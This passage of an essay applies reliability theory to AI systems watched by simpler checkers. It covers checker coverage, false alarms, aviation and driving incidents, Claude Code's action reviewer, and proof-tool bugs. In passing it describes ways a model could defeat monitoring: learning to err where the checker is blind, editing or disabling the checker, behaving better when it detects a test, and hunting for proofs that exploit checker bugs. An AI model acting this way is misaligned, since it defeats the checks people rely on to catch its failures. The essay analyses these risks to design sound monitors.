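P(A fails during δt and B misses it) ≤ P(A fails during δt and B is imperfect)

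As before, B's imperfection says nothing about whether A will fail in this particular interval, and the right-hand side equals P(A fails during δt) × pB1. Dividing both sides by δt and letting the interval shrink to zero turns the probabilities into rates:

missed-failure rate ≤ fA × pB1

Suppose an AI system flies an unmanned aircraft out of its permitted airspace once in 10,000 hours on average, and pB1 is 10⁻³, which Littlewood and Rushby call a relatively modest claim. The checker would then miss such an event at most once in ten million hours on average. Littlewood and Rushby see their result as a possible foundation for an existing rule in aircraft guidelines, which allows a system that needs the highest level of assurance, Level A, to consist of a Level C primary system and a Level A monitor.

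For a system that faces separate demands, multiplying the pfd by the number of demands per unit of time also gives a failure rate. A reactor protection system with a pfd of 10⁻⁵ and one demand a year fails once in 100,000 years on average. An AI system with the same pfd and 10,000 demands a day fails every ten days on average. A bound that is excellent for a reactor can therefore be poor for a busy AI service, although the average leaves out a lot in both cases.

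### When the primary system fails where the checker is blind

If a developer trains an AI model by rewarding outputs that its checker passes, the model may learn to avoid the mistakes the checker flags and keep making the ones it misses. Even without such training, the model could tend to make mistakes that the checker misses if the model and checker share a weakness.

Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, show that a checker's coverage, the share of the primary system's failures that it flags, depends on which primary system it checks and what demands that system receives. This is a serious problem for any argument that relies on coverage. In their model, changing the primary system or the demands while the checker stays the same can in principle move the coverage to any value between zero and one, although they think the extremes are unlikely. Improving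 the primary system can even make the pair worse, if a repair removes a fault that the checker would have caught and introduces one that it misses. A developer who has measured that a checker catches 99% of one model's errors can't assume that it will catch 99% of the next model's.

The product bound contains no coverage figure because it already assumes that an imperfect checker catches none of the primary system's failures. Training that drives all of those failures into the checker's blind spots therefore cannot make the pair worse than the bound allows, and a perfect checker has no blind spots. Littlewood and Rushby make a similar point about assessment: assessors may well learn something from the primary system's failures about how an imperfect checker would fail, but the worst-case assumption already allows for this.

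However, pA must include all of the primary system's failures. If testers recorded a failure only when the checker flagged it, training against the checker would lower the measured pA without lowering the real one.

The worst-case assumption does not help if the primary system can alter the checker. The proof assumes that a perfect checker will act correctly on every demand, which is false if an AI agent can edit its files, switch it off or block its signals. The pair can then fail when A fails, even if B is perfect, so it may be no better than A alone. With the earlier numbers, its pfd could be 10⁻³ instead of 10⁻⁵. This is an inference from the proof, which Littlewood and Rushby wrote with conventional software in mind. Partitioning is a standard remedy, and Bloomfield and Rushby require designers to separate the critical parts of a system from the rest. For an AI agent, this could mean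 running the checker on separate hardware under permissions that the agent cannot change.

The assumption also doesn't help if the primary system fails more often in use than it did in testing. Users may make harder demands of an AI system than the testers did, and a model that can detect a test may behave better during it. The bound rises in proportion to the true pA, so if the primary system fails ten times as often in use as in testing, the bound is ten times higher.

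The pair's pfd cannot exceed pB, even if the primary system fails on every demand. In the example, this limit would be 10⁻², a thousand times the original bound but a hundred times lower than the pfd without a checker. A claim about faults is also less sensitive to changes in use than a claim about failure rates. According to Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, a claim about faults remains valid in any new use with the same range of demands and the same required responses, however often each demand occurs. A change in the mix of demands therefore affects pA but not pB, while new kinds of demand can affect both.

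### What the average hides

With pA = 10⁻³ and pB = 10⁻², a million demands produce at most ten failures on average. Hardly any pair would have about ten, because there is a 99% chance that the checker is perfect and there are no failures, and a 1% chance that it is imperfect and there could be about a thousand.

The chance of getting through n demands without a failure is at least

(1 − pB) + pB × (1 − pA)ⁿ

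This formula adapts one for a single program in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014). The first term is the chance that the checker is perfect. It does not depend on n, so the chance that the pair ever fails is at most pB, however many demands it faces. The table compares the worst case under the bound with an ordinary system that has the same average pfd of 10⁻⁵ but fails at random.

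| Demands | Average number of failures (both) | Chance of any failure: pair with a possibly perfect checker | Chance of any failure: ordinary system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.6% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 1% | 10% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 1% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 1% | over 99.9% |

Over a short period the two are nearly equally likely to run without failure, but over a long one the pair with the possibly perfect checker is far more likely to do so. Zhao and colleagues make the same comparison by starting from a target of 99% confidence that no failure will occur. To meet it, an ordinary system needs a pfd of about 10⁻⁴ for 100 demands, 10⁻⁵ for 1,000 and 10⁻⁶ for 10,000, while 99% confidence that a system is perfect is enough for any number of demands.

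The drawback is that the bad outcome, if it happens, is much worse than the average. Strigini and Povyakalo give the example of aircraft software that has a 90% chance of containing no catastrophic fault. That probability alone could satisfy the official requirement that nobody should anticipate a catastrophic failure in the whole life of the aircraft type. But if a faulty version would fail on 1% of flights, they expect that people would find the risk unacceptable and want evidence that the failure rate is low even if the software has a fault.

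In a pair, the primary system supplies that evidence, because the pair is never worse than A alone. Pairs with the same product can therefore carry very different risks. A primary system with a pfd of 10⁻¹ and a checker with a pB of 10⁻⁴ also have a bound of 10⁻⁵. In a million demands, this pair has only one chance in 10,000 of failing at all, but if the checker is faulty, the pair could fail about 100,000 times. If that outcome would be intolerable, a very good checker does not make a poor primary system acceptable.

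Widespread deployment makes this more important, because every copy of a faulty checker has the same fault. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use the same AI system with the same checker, and each faces 1,000 demands. There is a 99% chance that no hospital has a missed failure and a 1% chance that, in the worst case, about 630 of them have at least one. If each hospital instead had a checker from a different developer, with an independent 1% chance of a fault, about ten hospitals would have a faulty checker, and in the worst case about six would have a missed failure. The average number of affected hospitals is about six in both cases.

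The shared checker is much better if a single failure anywhere would be intolerable, since it will probably prevent all failures. If a health service could cope with six failures but not with 630, separate checkers may be safer, although developers who work separately can still make the same mistakes. An AI company that supplies the same checker with every copy of its model has in effect chosen a shared checker.

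Operators may be able to limit the number of failures. In the worst case, the first missed failure would come after about 1,000 demands, when each hospital had faced about one, and it would prove that the checker was imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby hold that if testing or analysis before approval reveals a fault, engineers must replace the whole checker, and the same reasoning applies in service. If every hospital stopped using the system at once, there would be a handful of failures instead of a thousand. Somebody would have to notice the first failure and be able to stop all the copies, which is plausible for an overheating reactor but less so for subtly wrong advice.

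A good record is harder to interpret. The worst-case assumption is that an imperfect checker never catches anything, so a single catch would prove the checker perfect, which is absurd. Strigini and Povyakalo warn, in their analysis of single programs, that an assumption that is pessimistic before testing can lead to optimistic conclusions afterwards. Assessors can safely use the worst-case assumption to bound the pair's pfd, but to learn from the checker's record they must also consider checkers with small faults, which catch most failures and miss a few.

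## False alarms and the cost of stopping the system

A checker that can stop the primary system can also stop it when nothing is wrong. A missed failure requires errors by both the primary system and the checker, but a false alarm requires only an error by the checker. Even a safe stop has a drawback. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, a failed train halts safely but is then out of service for a while.

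### The false-alarm rate

Littlewood and Rushby derive the rate of false alarms in much the same way as the rate of missed failures. Let pB2 be the probability that the checker (B) is imperfect with respect to false alarms, meaning that it would raise an alarm in at least one safe situation. During a short interval δt in which nothing is wrong,

P(alarm) = P(alarm, given that B is imperfect) × pB2 + P(alarm, given that B is perfect) × (1 − pB2)

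The last term is zero, because a perfect checker never raises a false alarm. Turning this into a rate, as before, gives

false-alarm rate ≤ fB2|np × pB2

fB2|np is the rate at which B raises false alarms if it is not perfect ("np"). The result is an upper bound because the derivation treats the primary system as if it always behaved safely.

The bound on missed failures contains no error rate for an imperfect checker, because it assumes that such a checker misses every failure. The equivalent assumption for false alarms would be that an imperfect checker raises an alarm every time it runs, which may be many times a second. A bound based on that assumption would be useless, so assessors have to estimate the false-alarm rate.

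Assessors will be unsure of both the false-alarm rate of an imperfect checker and the probability that the checker is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby write FB2|np and PB2 for the averages of the assessors' beliefs about these two numbers, and multiply the averages, assuming the beliefs are independent. They see no reason why the false-alarm rate should depend on the probability of imperfection. One possible reason is careless development, which could increase both and make the product too low.

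### Weighing the two errors

Littlewood and Rushby combine the checker's two errors in one formula:

risk per unit of time ≤ c1 × (M1 + FA × PB1) + c2 × (M2 + FB2|np × PB2)

- c1 is the cost of a missed failure and c2 the cost of a false alarm. Both are worst-case costs on a single financial scale, which can include lost business and reputation.
- FA and PB1 are the assessors' average values for fA and pB1, the two factors in the bound on missed failures: the primary system's failure rate and the probability that the checker can miss a failure.
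- FB2|np and PB2 are the false-alarm quantities defined above.
- M1 and M2 are the rates of missed failures and false alarms that come from parts the two systems share, such as sensors.

If each undetected exit costs $10 million, the unmanned aircraft that leaves its permitted airspace once in 10,000 hours carries a risk of $1,000 an hour without a checker. A checker with a PB1 of 10⁻³ reduces this to $1 an hour, leaving aside M1 and M2.

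The cost of false alarms depends on how the checker stops the aircraft. If it hands control to a conventional guidance system and the flight loses a few minutes, a false alarm might cost $100. If it shuts down the engine and destroys the aircraft, a false alarm might cost $1 million. The table shows the total risk per hour in each case.

| Checker | False alarm costs $100 | False alarm costs $1 million |
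|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| PB2 = 10⁻³, one false alarm an hour if imperfect | $1.10 | $1,001 |
| PB2 = 10⁻⁶, one false alarm an hour if imperfect | $1.00 | $2 |
| PB2 = 10⁻³, one false alarm in 1,000 hours if imperfect | $1.00 | $2 |

All three checkers are nearly equally good when false alarms cost little, but when they cost a lot, the first checker is slightly worse than having no checker. The formula also leaves out the cost of justified stops. If these stops also destroy the aircraft, they add $100 an hour, which no improvement to the checker can reduce.

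This is why Littlewood and Rushby consider a PB1 of 10⁻³ enough for missed failures but say that a PB2 of 10⁻⁶ may be necessary for false alarms. PB1 multiplies FA, which is already small if the primary system is reasonably reliable. False alarms come from the checker alone, so PB2 itself must be very small unless a false alarm does little harm or assessors can show that FB2|np is small.

About 4,600 hours of representative testing without a false alarm would support a false-alarm rate of at most 10⁻³ an hour with 99% confidence. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that a value of this order could relax the requirement on PB2 from 10⁻⁶ to about 10⁻³, as in the last row of the table. The test must produce no false alarms, since a single one would prove the checker imperfect.

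### Testing for false alarms

False alarms are easier to test for than missed failures because ordinary operation supplies the test cases. The checker can also run without the power to act. *Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data* (2026) describes a learned emergency brake for cars that ran in this "shadow mode" for its first 10 million kilometres. The software logged each decision to brake but did not apply the brakes, and experts reviewed every decision. If a brake completed 10 million kilometres with no false triggers, its makers could claim with 99% confidence that it averaged at most one per 2.2 million kilometres.

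Short tests cannot measure low false-alarm rates. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) compares monitors at false-alarm rates from one every two minutes to two a minute. A rate of one an hour would be more relevant to real use, but the 50 minutes of driving data available were too short to measure it.

Someone must also decide which alarms were false. *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (2025) explains that this is hard on real roads because sensors have limits and because, once the emergency braking system or the driver has intervened, it may be unclear whether there would have been a collision.

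### Flight 903

A checker can work as specified and still raise a harmful false alarm. On 12 May 1997, American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 flying from Boston to Miami, went out of control at 16,000 feet. It stalled repeatedly, rolled steeply to both sides and fell more than 3,000 feet. One passenger was seriously injured.

*Safety Recommendation* (1998), a letter from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) to the aviation regulator, explains that the computers driving the cockpit displays monitored flight data for implausibly fast changes. If the roll angle changed by more than 40 degrees a second, a computer would reset and test itself for several seconds, in case the data were unreliable. But the aircraft really was rolling that fast. The captain said the displays disappeared for two or three seconds, and the first officer said this happened "when the situation was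 at its gravest". During that time, the pilots had only standby instruments for attitude, airspeed and altitude.

Littlewood and Rushby point out that the monitor did not fail. Its designers meant it to detect faulty data but specified a check for fast changes, which are a poor indicator of faulty data when an aircraft is out of control. A claim of perfection covers only how well the program checks the specified property, so even a PB2 of zero would not have prevented this alarm. How well that property matches the real event varies from one occasion to the next, so engineers have to measure it as a reliability.

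Ordinary test flights would probably not have revealed the problem either, because airliners rarely roll that fast in normal flight. Airbus told the NTSB that this was the first report of such a reset during an upset. The alarm was most likely to occur when the pilots most needed their displays, so an average cost would have understated the danger, which is a good reason to use the worst-case cost for c2.

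The NTSB recommended changing the software so it would not reset the displays during an upset. Littlewood and Rushby doubt that anyone could have built a much better monitor. They would have considered changing the design instead, for example by adding checksums, which can reveal corrupted data without judging whether a manoeuvre is plausible.

### Unnecessary braking on the road

Emergency braking shows how much the consequences of a false alarm can vary. *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, covers about 250,000 Daimler trucks whose emergency brakes may react to obstacles that are not there. The regulator reviewed 347 reports, of which 24 involved a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a death.

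By contrast, NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) covers reports about 25,900 of 695,000 Tesla cars and found no crashes among them. The unexpected braking came from cruise control and driver assistance, not the separate emergency brake. The cars typically slowed by 10 to 20 mph, and drivers usually overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator. NHTSA closed the investigation without requiring any action. Neither set of reports shows how often false braking happens, because many drivers never report it and those who crash are probably more likely to report it.

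One way to set a limit on false alarms is to compare the checker with human drivers. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes an example from ISO 21448, a safety standard for driving functions, in which the emergency braking system must not brake unintentionally more often than people cause rear-end collisions. This limit is conservative because not every unintended braking leads to a collision.

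Designers can reduce false alarms by making the checker wait for more evidence, but it will then miss more real dangers. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) tests a last-resort brake that acts only after consecutive sensor scans agree. In simulations of vehicles and other objects crossing the automated vehicle's path, the brake activated unnecessarily in 799 of 71,497 harmless cases, or 1.1%. It also failed to activate in 24% of the 34,663 collisions that braking could have avoided.

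### Pressure to loosen the checker or switch it off

Uber made a similar trade-off in the test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's emergency braking was part of the driving software rather than a separate checker, but the engineers were also worried about false alarms. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), they programmed the car to suppress braking for one second whenever it detected an emergency that called for harsh braking. During that second, the software could recheck the hazard or the human operator could take over.

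The car detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, while travelling at 43 mph. It did not alert the operator, who was looking away from the road. After the one-second delay, 0.2 seconds remained. The software was designed to brake hard only if that would prevent the collision altogether, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car was still moving at about 39 mph when it hit the pedestrian.

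The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment among the contributing factors. It accepted that briefly suppressing braking might be technically reasonable in a system under development. But it found that designing the system not to brake hard when a crash was unavoidable had made the tests more dangerous.

The car also had Volvo's own emergency brake, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. This was because of possible radar interference and the lack of a rule for conflicting brake commands, not because of false alarms. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, assuming ideal sensors. The brake prevented the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three.

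Uber later removed the one-second delay and reported no increase in false alarms. But it had also lowered its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph, so this is weak evidence that the delay was unnecessary.

Suppressing an alarm makes even less sense when a false alarm would do little harm. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer suppressed the device's alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms, but a false alarm would probably have meant only some routine troubleshooting for the pilots.

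Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports the trade-off between false alarms and misses for a language model that reviews the actions of Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, and blocks those that look dangerous. A quick first pass blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding a more careful second check of the actions it flagged reduced false alarms to 0.4% but increased misses to 17%. The false-alarm rates come from 10,000 real actions, but the miss rates come from only 52.

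This checker is known to raise false alarms, so PB2, the probability that it can raise them, is one. Only their frequency and the disruption they cause matter. Even if the checker wrongly blocks just 0.4% of harmless actions, there is a 55% chance of at least one false alarm in 200 such actions, assuming they occur independently. Anthropic therefore limited the disruption from each false alarm. The agent is told why the checker blocked the action and usually finds another way to proceed. The system stops and turns to a human only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

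If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the second look prevents about 81 false alarms and adds about 0.1 missed dangers per 1,000 actions. It is worthwhile only if a missed danger is less than about 780 times as bad as a false alarm. Deleting a production database could easily be worse than 780 retries, so on these assumptions the stricter first pass alone might be better. But this calculation assumes that people will leave the checker switched on.

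Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that without auto mode, Claude Code asks users to approve commands, and they approve 97% of the requests. About 62% of users have at some point turned off these requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions start with the requests turned off.

Users who keep approval requests on may stop reading them. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected only 13.6% of these commands, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual.

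Switching a checker off can matter far more than its faults. If users turn it off a quarter of the time, and the primary system fails equally often with and without it, the missed-failure rate is at most

FA × (0.25 + 0.75 × PB1)

A checker with a PB1 of 10⁻³ that people may switch off lowers the bound on missed failures by a factor of only four, not a thousand, and making it more likely to be perfect barely helps. A checker with a PB1 of 10⁻² that nobody switches off would have a bound 25 times lower than the first checker's.

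## What supports a claim that a simple program has no faults

The bounds on a checked system all need a value for the probability that the checker is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby consider values from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ credible for a simple program that its developers have examined thoroughly. They admit that nobody has experience in assessing such probabilities. They used 10⁻² in their example because it seemed very conservative.

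Assessors cannot establish the probability that a program has a fault by counting faulty programs. To show with 99% confidence that this probability is at most 10⁻², they would need about 460 programs from the same development process, all known to be free of faults. For 10⁻⁴, they would need about 46,000. They therefore have to argue mainly from what they know about the program itself.

### What each kind of evidence leaves in doubt

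A program's limited function makes it possible to gather the other evidence that it has no faults. For example, a program that compares a temperature with a limit and trips a reactor has few paths, so a reviewer can follow them all. But the program's author and the reviewer may misunderstand even a very small program in the same way.

A formal specification states in logic what the program must do. Writing one forces engineers to settle cases that prose leaves vague, but the specification can still be wrong. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, considers this possibility the largest doubt about a verified program. He mentions a group of specifications, some from industry, that nobody had analysed with software tools. When researchers used such tools on them, they found flaws in most. Contradictions are especially dangerous, because a tool can prove anything from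 them, including that a faulty program is correct.

Engineers can check a specification for gaps by trying to prove properties that should follow from it, but they have to think of the right properties to try. For example, a guard that keeps an unmanned aircraft inside its airspace should sound an alarm when the aircraft's position is unknown. If the specification requires an alarm only when the measured position is outside that airspace, the proof will fail and reveal the gap.

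A machine-checked proof shows that the program meets its specification in every case the model of the program allows, which testing cannot do. But the model may leave something out. Engineers may prove a design correct and then translate it into code by hand, or reason about exact numbers when the machine rounds them. Most proofs also assume that the compiler and processor work correctly.

The proof tool itself may be unsound, meaning that it can accept a false statement. Many tools reduce this risk by passing every step of a proof through a small kernel, so that only the kernel has to be correct. One such tool, HOL Light, has a kernel of about 400 lines, and a stronger version of HOL Light has been used to prove that kernel sound.

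Engineers can generate a checker from its specification instead of writing one by hand and verifying it. Littlewood and Rushby point to tools that turn a formal requirement into a monitor that provably raises an alarm as soon as the requirement is violated. This avoids hand-coding mistakes, but any error in the specification carries over into the monitor. A fault in the generator could also affect every monitor it produces.

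Testers can run the finished checker on its real hardware and see whether it fails. Rushby would test even a fully verified program thoroughly, because tests probe the assumptions behind the proof. Software can generate test cases and their expected results from the specification. These tests help show that the compiled program behaves like the model, but they cannot reveal errors in the specification.

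### How assessors might arrive at a number

Rushby divides the doubt about a verified program into three parts. He believes that a careful assessor could assign about 10⁻⁴ to errors in the formal statements, a similar value to gaps in what the proof covers, and 10⁻⁵ or less to an unsound tool. The probability that at least one of these has gone wrong is at most their sum:

10⁻⁴ + 10⁻⁴ + 10⁻⁵ = 2.1 × 10⁻⁴

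These values are judgements from experience. Rushby also started from what a system might need. If the primary system has a pfd of 10⁻⁴, he suggests asking for a similar probability of imperfection in the checker, and he divides up that probability.

His sum leaves out the chance that the requirements are wrong before anyone formalises them, although he thinks this is the main source of failure in safety-critical systems. He omits it because a checker's requirements come straight from the safety case, so an error there would cast doubt on the whole certification. But a checker built to the wrong requirement still misses failures, so the final claim has to allow for such errors somewhere.

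The guidelines for aircraft software offer some indirect support. They set 65 objectives for Level B software, which may fail only about once in 10⁷ hours, and 66 for Level A software, which may fail only about once in 10⁹. Rushby finds it hard to see how one more objective, a stricter rule on how thoroughly tests exercise the code, could make failures a hundred times rarer. He thinks the scheme makes more sense if meeting the objectives counts as evidence that the program is perfect.

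Littlewood and Rushby argue that the good service record of such software supports a very low probability that a given program has any faults. But the record supports a low failure rate more directly than it supports the absence of faults, because programs with faults too obscure to have caused an accident yet would have the same record.

### Where verified programs have failed

The best-known verified program is seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C. Klein and colleagues announced a proof that it was correct in 2009, after about 20 person-years of work. Testing had found 16 defects in the C code, and the proof work uncovered another 144. The proof relied on the compiler, some assembly code and the hardware being correct. Later work extended it to the compiled program, but it still relied on the hardware. In 2018, researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw in many Intel processors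 that let programs read memory the operating system was supposed to protect. The developers of seL4 had to change their version for those processors.

*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts the C compiler CompCert among the first major successes of large-scale verification. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested it with randomly generated programs that exposed more than 325 bugs across the compilers they examined. They used about six years of processor time on CompCert and found no case where its verified part produced wrong code. The faults they found in CompCert were in parts the proof did not cover and in the model of the target processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction.

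*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 faults in three verified systems that each run across several computers. Eleven were in the unverified code that connected the proven parts to the operating system and the network, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. None were in the protocols that the developers had proved correct.

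All three of these systems had faults, a far higher proportion than one in a hundred. But they were research prototypes that did much more than a simple checker does, so they are weak evidence about the right value for a trip system.

Rushby ranked errors in the formal statements above gaps in coverage, but the gaps caused most of the faults in these systems. A checker that reads a few sensors and sends one signal has fewer places for such gaps, so keeping its connections to the outside simple may matter as much as keeping the program short.

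### Faults in the proof checkers

Proof tools have faults too, even in the kernels that are meant to be small enough to trust. Sozeau and colleagues noted in *Coq Coq Correct!* (2020) that people had found about one critical bug a year in Coq, a widely used proof assistant now called Rocq.

The developers of Lean, another proof assistant, fixed two kernel bugs within a week in July 2026. Either bug could make Lean accept a proof of "False", from which any statement follows. Patrick Hulin found the first bug with help from the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the release notes in Lean (2026), an attacker could exploit this bug only by running a program in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted. The bug did not affect comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking possibly dishonest proofs.

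The other bug was more serious. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous statement about whole numbers. He had produced it with AI assistance, and Lean accepted it. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* reports that Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "False" three days later, and that the developers released a fix within an hour of his report.

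The fault was in how the kernel handled nested inductive types, such as a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-72844* (2026) explains that the kernel replaced part of such a definition with a simpler substitute without checking the original. Exploits worked even when people used comparator. An independently written checker called nanoda did not have this bug but had a different one. The release notes in Lean (2026) warn that a single proof could exploit both.

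Another fault was outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean marking a short, meaningless proof of the theorem as correct. The proof exploited a mistake in a basic function for splitting text. This mistake affected all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1.

These bugs do not refute Rushby's value of 10⁻⁵. He knew in 2009 that all the major tools had had flaws, but he knew of no one who had used a false result from them. The relevant probability is that the checker's own proof relies on a bug, and an honest author is unlikely to stumble on one.

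A proof is harder to trust when an AI system has tried one after another until the tool accepted one, since the search could end with an invalid proof that the tool accepts because of a bug. A second proof checker protects well against accidents, but less well against an author searching for an invalid proof that both will accept. Before accepting a value as low as 10⁻⁵, an assessor should want an AI-written proof to pass several independent checkers.

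### Why failure-free tests cannot establish perfection

Passing many tests can add confidence that a program has no faults, but it may not make up for weaknesses in the other evidence. *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2015) works out how much confidence it can add if assessors state only a few beliefs and the calculation assumes the worst about everything else.

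Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a checker is perfect and thinks there is a 1% chance that its pfd is 10⁻³ or more. That leaves a 9% chance that the checker has a fault but a pfd below 10⁻³, and the assessor doesn't say where in that range the pfd might be.

The checker then passes n tests. A perfect checker was certain to do so, while one with a pfd of 10⁻³ had a chance of only 0.999ⁿ. In the worst case, the remaining 9% sits on a pfd so close to zero that the checker was practically certain to pass as well. Let θ be the initial probability of perfection and x the probability that the pfd is at least y. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of perfection after the tests is then

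θ* = θ / (1 − x + x(1 − y)ⁿ)

As n grows, the last term disappears and θ* approaches θ / (1 − x) = 0.9 / 0.99, or about 0.909. The tests have then ruled out the 1% chance of a large fault, but not the 9% chance of a fault so small that the checker almost never fails. Even infinitely many successes cannot distinguish such a checker from a perfect one.

Zhao and colleagues call this result disappointing and ask whether a reasonable assessor could hold the beliefs that produce it. Those beliefs put 9% of the probability practically at zero, 1% at exactly 10⁻³ and nothing at any other non-zero value. The researchers suggest that most assessors would instead agree that every non-zero pfd is possible and that no single one has a positive probability of its own.

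Those two conditions barely change the result in their examples, because the probability can still pile up close to zero. They therefore also require that the curve describing the possible non-zero pfds has a single peak and does not shoot up to infinity at either end. To illustrate this, they use the beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between zero and one. In the worst case they found, a faulty checker's chance of passing n tests is b / (b + n), where b is about 2,300 in this example. The probability of perfection becomes

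θ* = θ / (θ + (1 − θ) × b / (b + n))

| Failure-free tests | Probability of perfection, worst case | Probability of perfection with the extra beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 90.6% | 92.8% |
| 10,000 | 90.9% | 98.0% |
| 100,000 | 90.9% | 99.75% |

With the extra beliefs, 100,000 tests reduce the probability of imperfection from 10% to 0.25%, well below Littlewood and Rushby's 1%. But almost all of this reduction comes from excluding curves concentrated near zero. Zhao and colleagues accept that a regulator could find a beta distribution too restrictive, and they have not proved that their worst case is the true worst case.

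Testing first removes the faults that cause failures most often, which is also a reason to expect any that remain to have tiny failure rates, like those in the IBM systems. An assessor who takes this seriously should assign more probability to failure rates near zero, where tests are least informative.

A very rare fault in the checker may do little harm, because a pair of channels never fails more often than its checker would alone. If the checker's probability of failure on demand is 10⁻⁹, the pair's is at most 10⁻⁹. Zhao and colleagues call a program "quasi-perfect" if it is close enough to perfection for a given purpose. Tests on representative demands can't show that a program has no faults, but they can make large faults implausible. An assessor who needs only a low failure rate over a limited number of demands can therefore learn more from such tests than the worst-case figure would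 imply.

### The record of similar products

Developers often point to their earlier systems as a reason to trust the next one. Zhao and colleagues turned this argument into a calculation in 2018. They treat a development process as a source of programs, of which some share is perfect. A further share, R, is imperfect but would still get through n demands without failure. If k earlier products have each survived n demands, the probability of that record is

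(share that is perfect + R)ᵏ

In one example, the claim is that at least 90% of the programs a process produces are perfect, so the probability that a program is imperfect is at most 0.1. The assessor starts with a 5% doubt about this claim and is 90% sure that the share of perfect programs is at least 99%. The assessor is also 95% sure that R is at least 0.9% and certain that it is below 0.95%. The doubt falls to 2.1% after ten earlier products with clean records, and to about 0.05% after 50.

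The record is informative because a poor process would probably have produced a visible failure by then. If just under 90% of programs were perfect and R were 0.95%, the chance of 50 clean records would be under 1%. If 99% were perfect, that chance would be more than 60%.

The result depends heavily on R, and few assessors could claim to know it so precisely. If the assessor allows for R being as high as 9.99%, ten clean records slightly increase doubt about the claim, from 5% to 5.2%, because the records could come from a process that makes many reliable but imperfect programs. Tests of a single program have the same problem.

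The paper presents its numbers only as illustrations and cautions that 50 similar products will seldom exist. Using a few products more heavily is a poor substitute. In a simpler version of the model, 50 products with 10,000 demands each reduced a 5% doubt to about 0.05%, while ten products with a million demands each reduced it only to 2.1%. The products must also be alike, ideally built by the same team using the same methods on similar problems.

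Developers also cannot simply count 50 installations of one checker as 50 products, because that would give the probability that the checker is imperfect at a randomly chosen site. The product bound requires the probability for the site where the primary system's pfd applies.

Even the best result in this example does not support a probability of imperfection below 0.1, which is ten times Littlewood and Rushby's conservative value. A track record can strengthen an argument from simplicity and proof, but it cannot replace that argument when the number of products is realistic.

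### When an AI system writes the proof

Proof has been the scarcest of these kinds of evidence because it takes so much expert work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tries to crash programs by feeding them huge numbers of unusual inputs. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs total about 180 million lines for the Rocq proof assistant.

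The researchers automatically converted existing OSS-Fuzz tests, which are small programs that each pass an input to a library, into formal specifications covering all inputs up to a certain size. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that 239 such test programs, once compiled, exit normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

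The proofs concern compiled code, so unlike the original proof of seL4, they do not assume that the compiler is correct. But they apply only to programs compiled for RISC-V processors and running in a model of that processor and of Linux. The same library on an Intel or ARM machine uses different compiled code, which the proofs do not cover. They also do not cover functions that the tests never call, larger inputs or faults in a real processor.

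Above all, proofs that a library never crashes do not show that it gives the right answer. A checker that reported "safe" on every demand could be proved never to crash, but it would miss every failure. A claim of perfection needs a written specification of when the checker should raise the alarm and a proof that it always does so in those cases.

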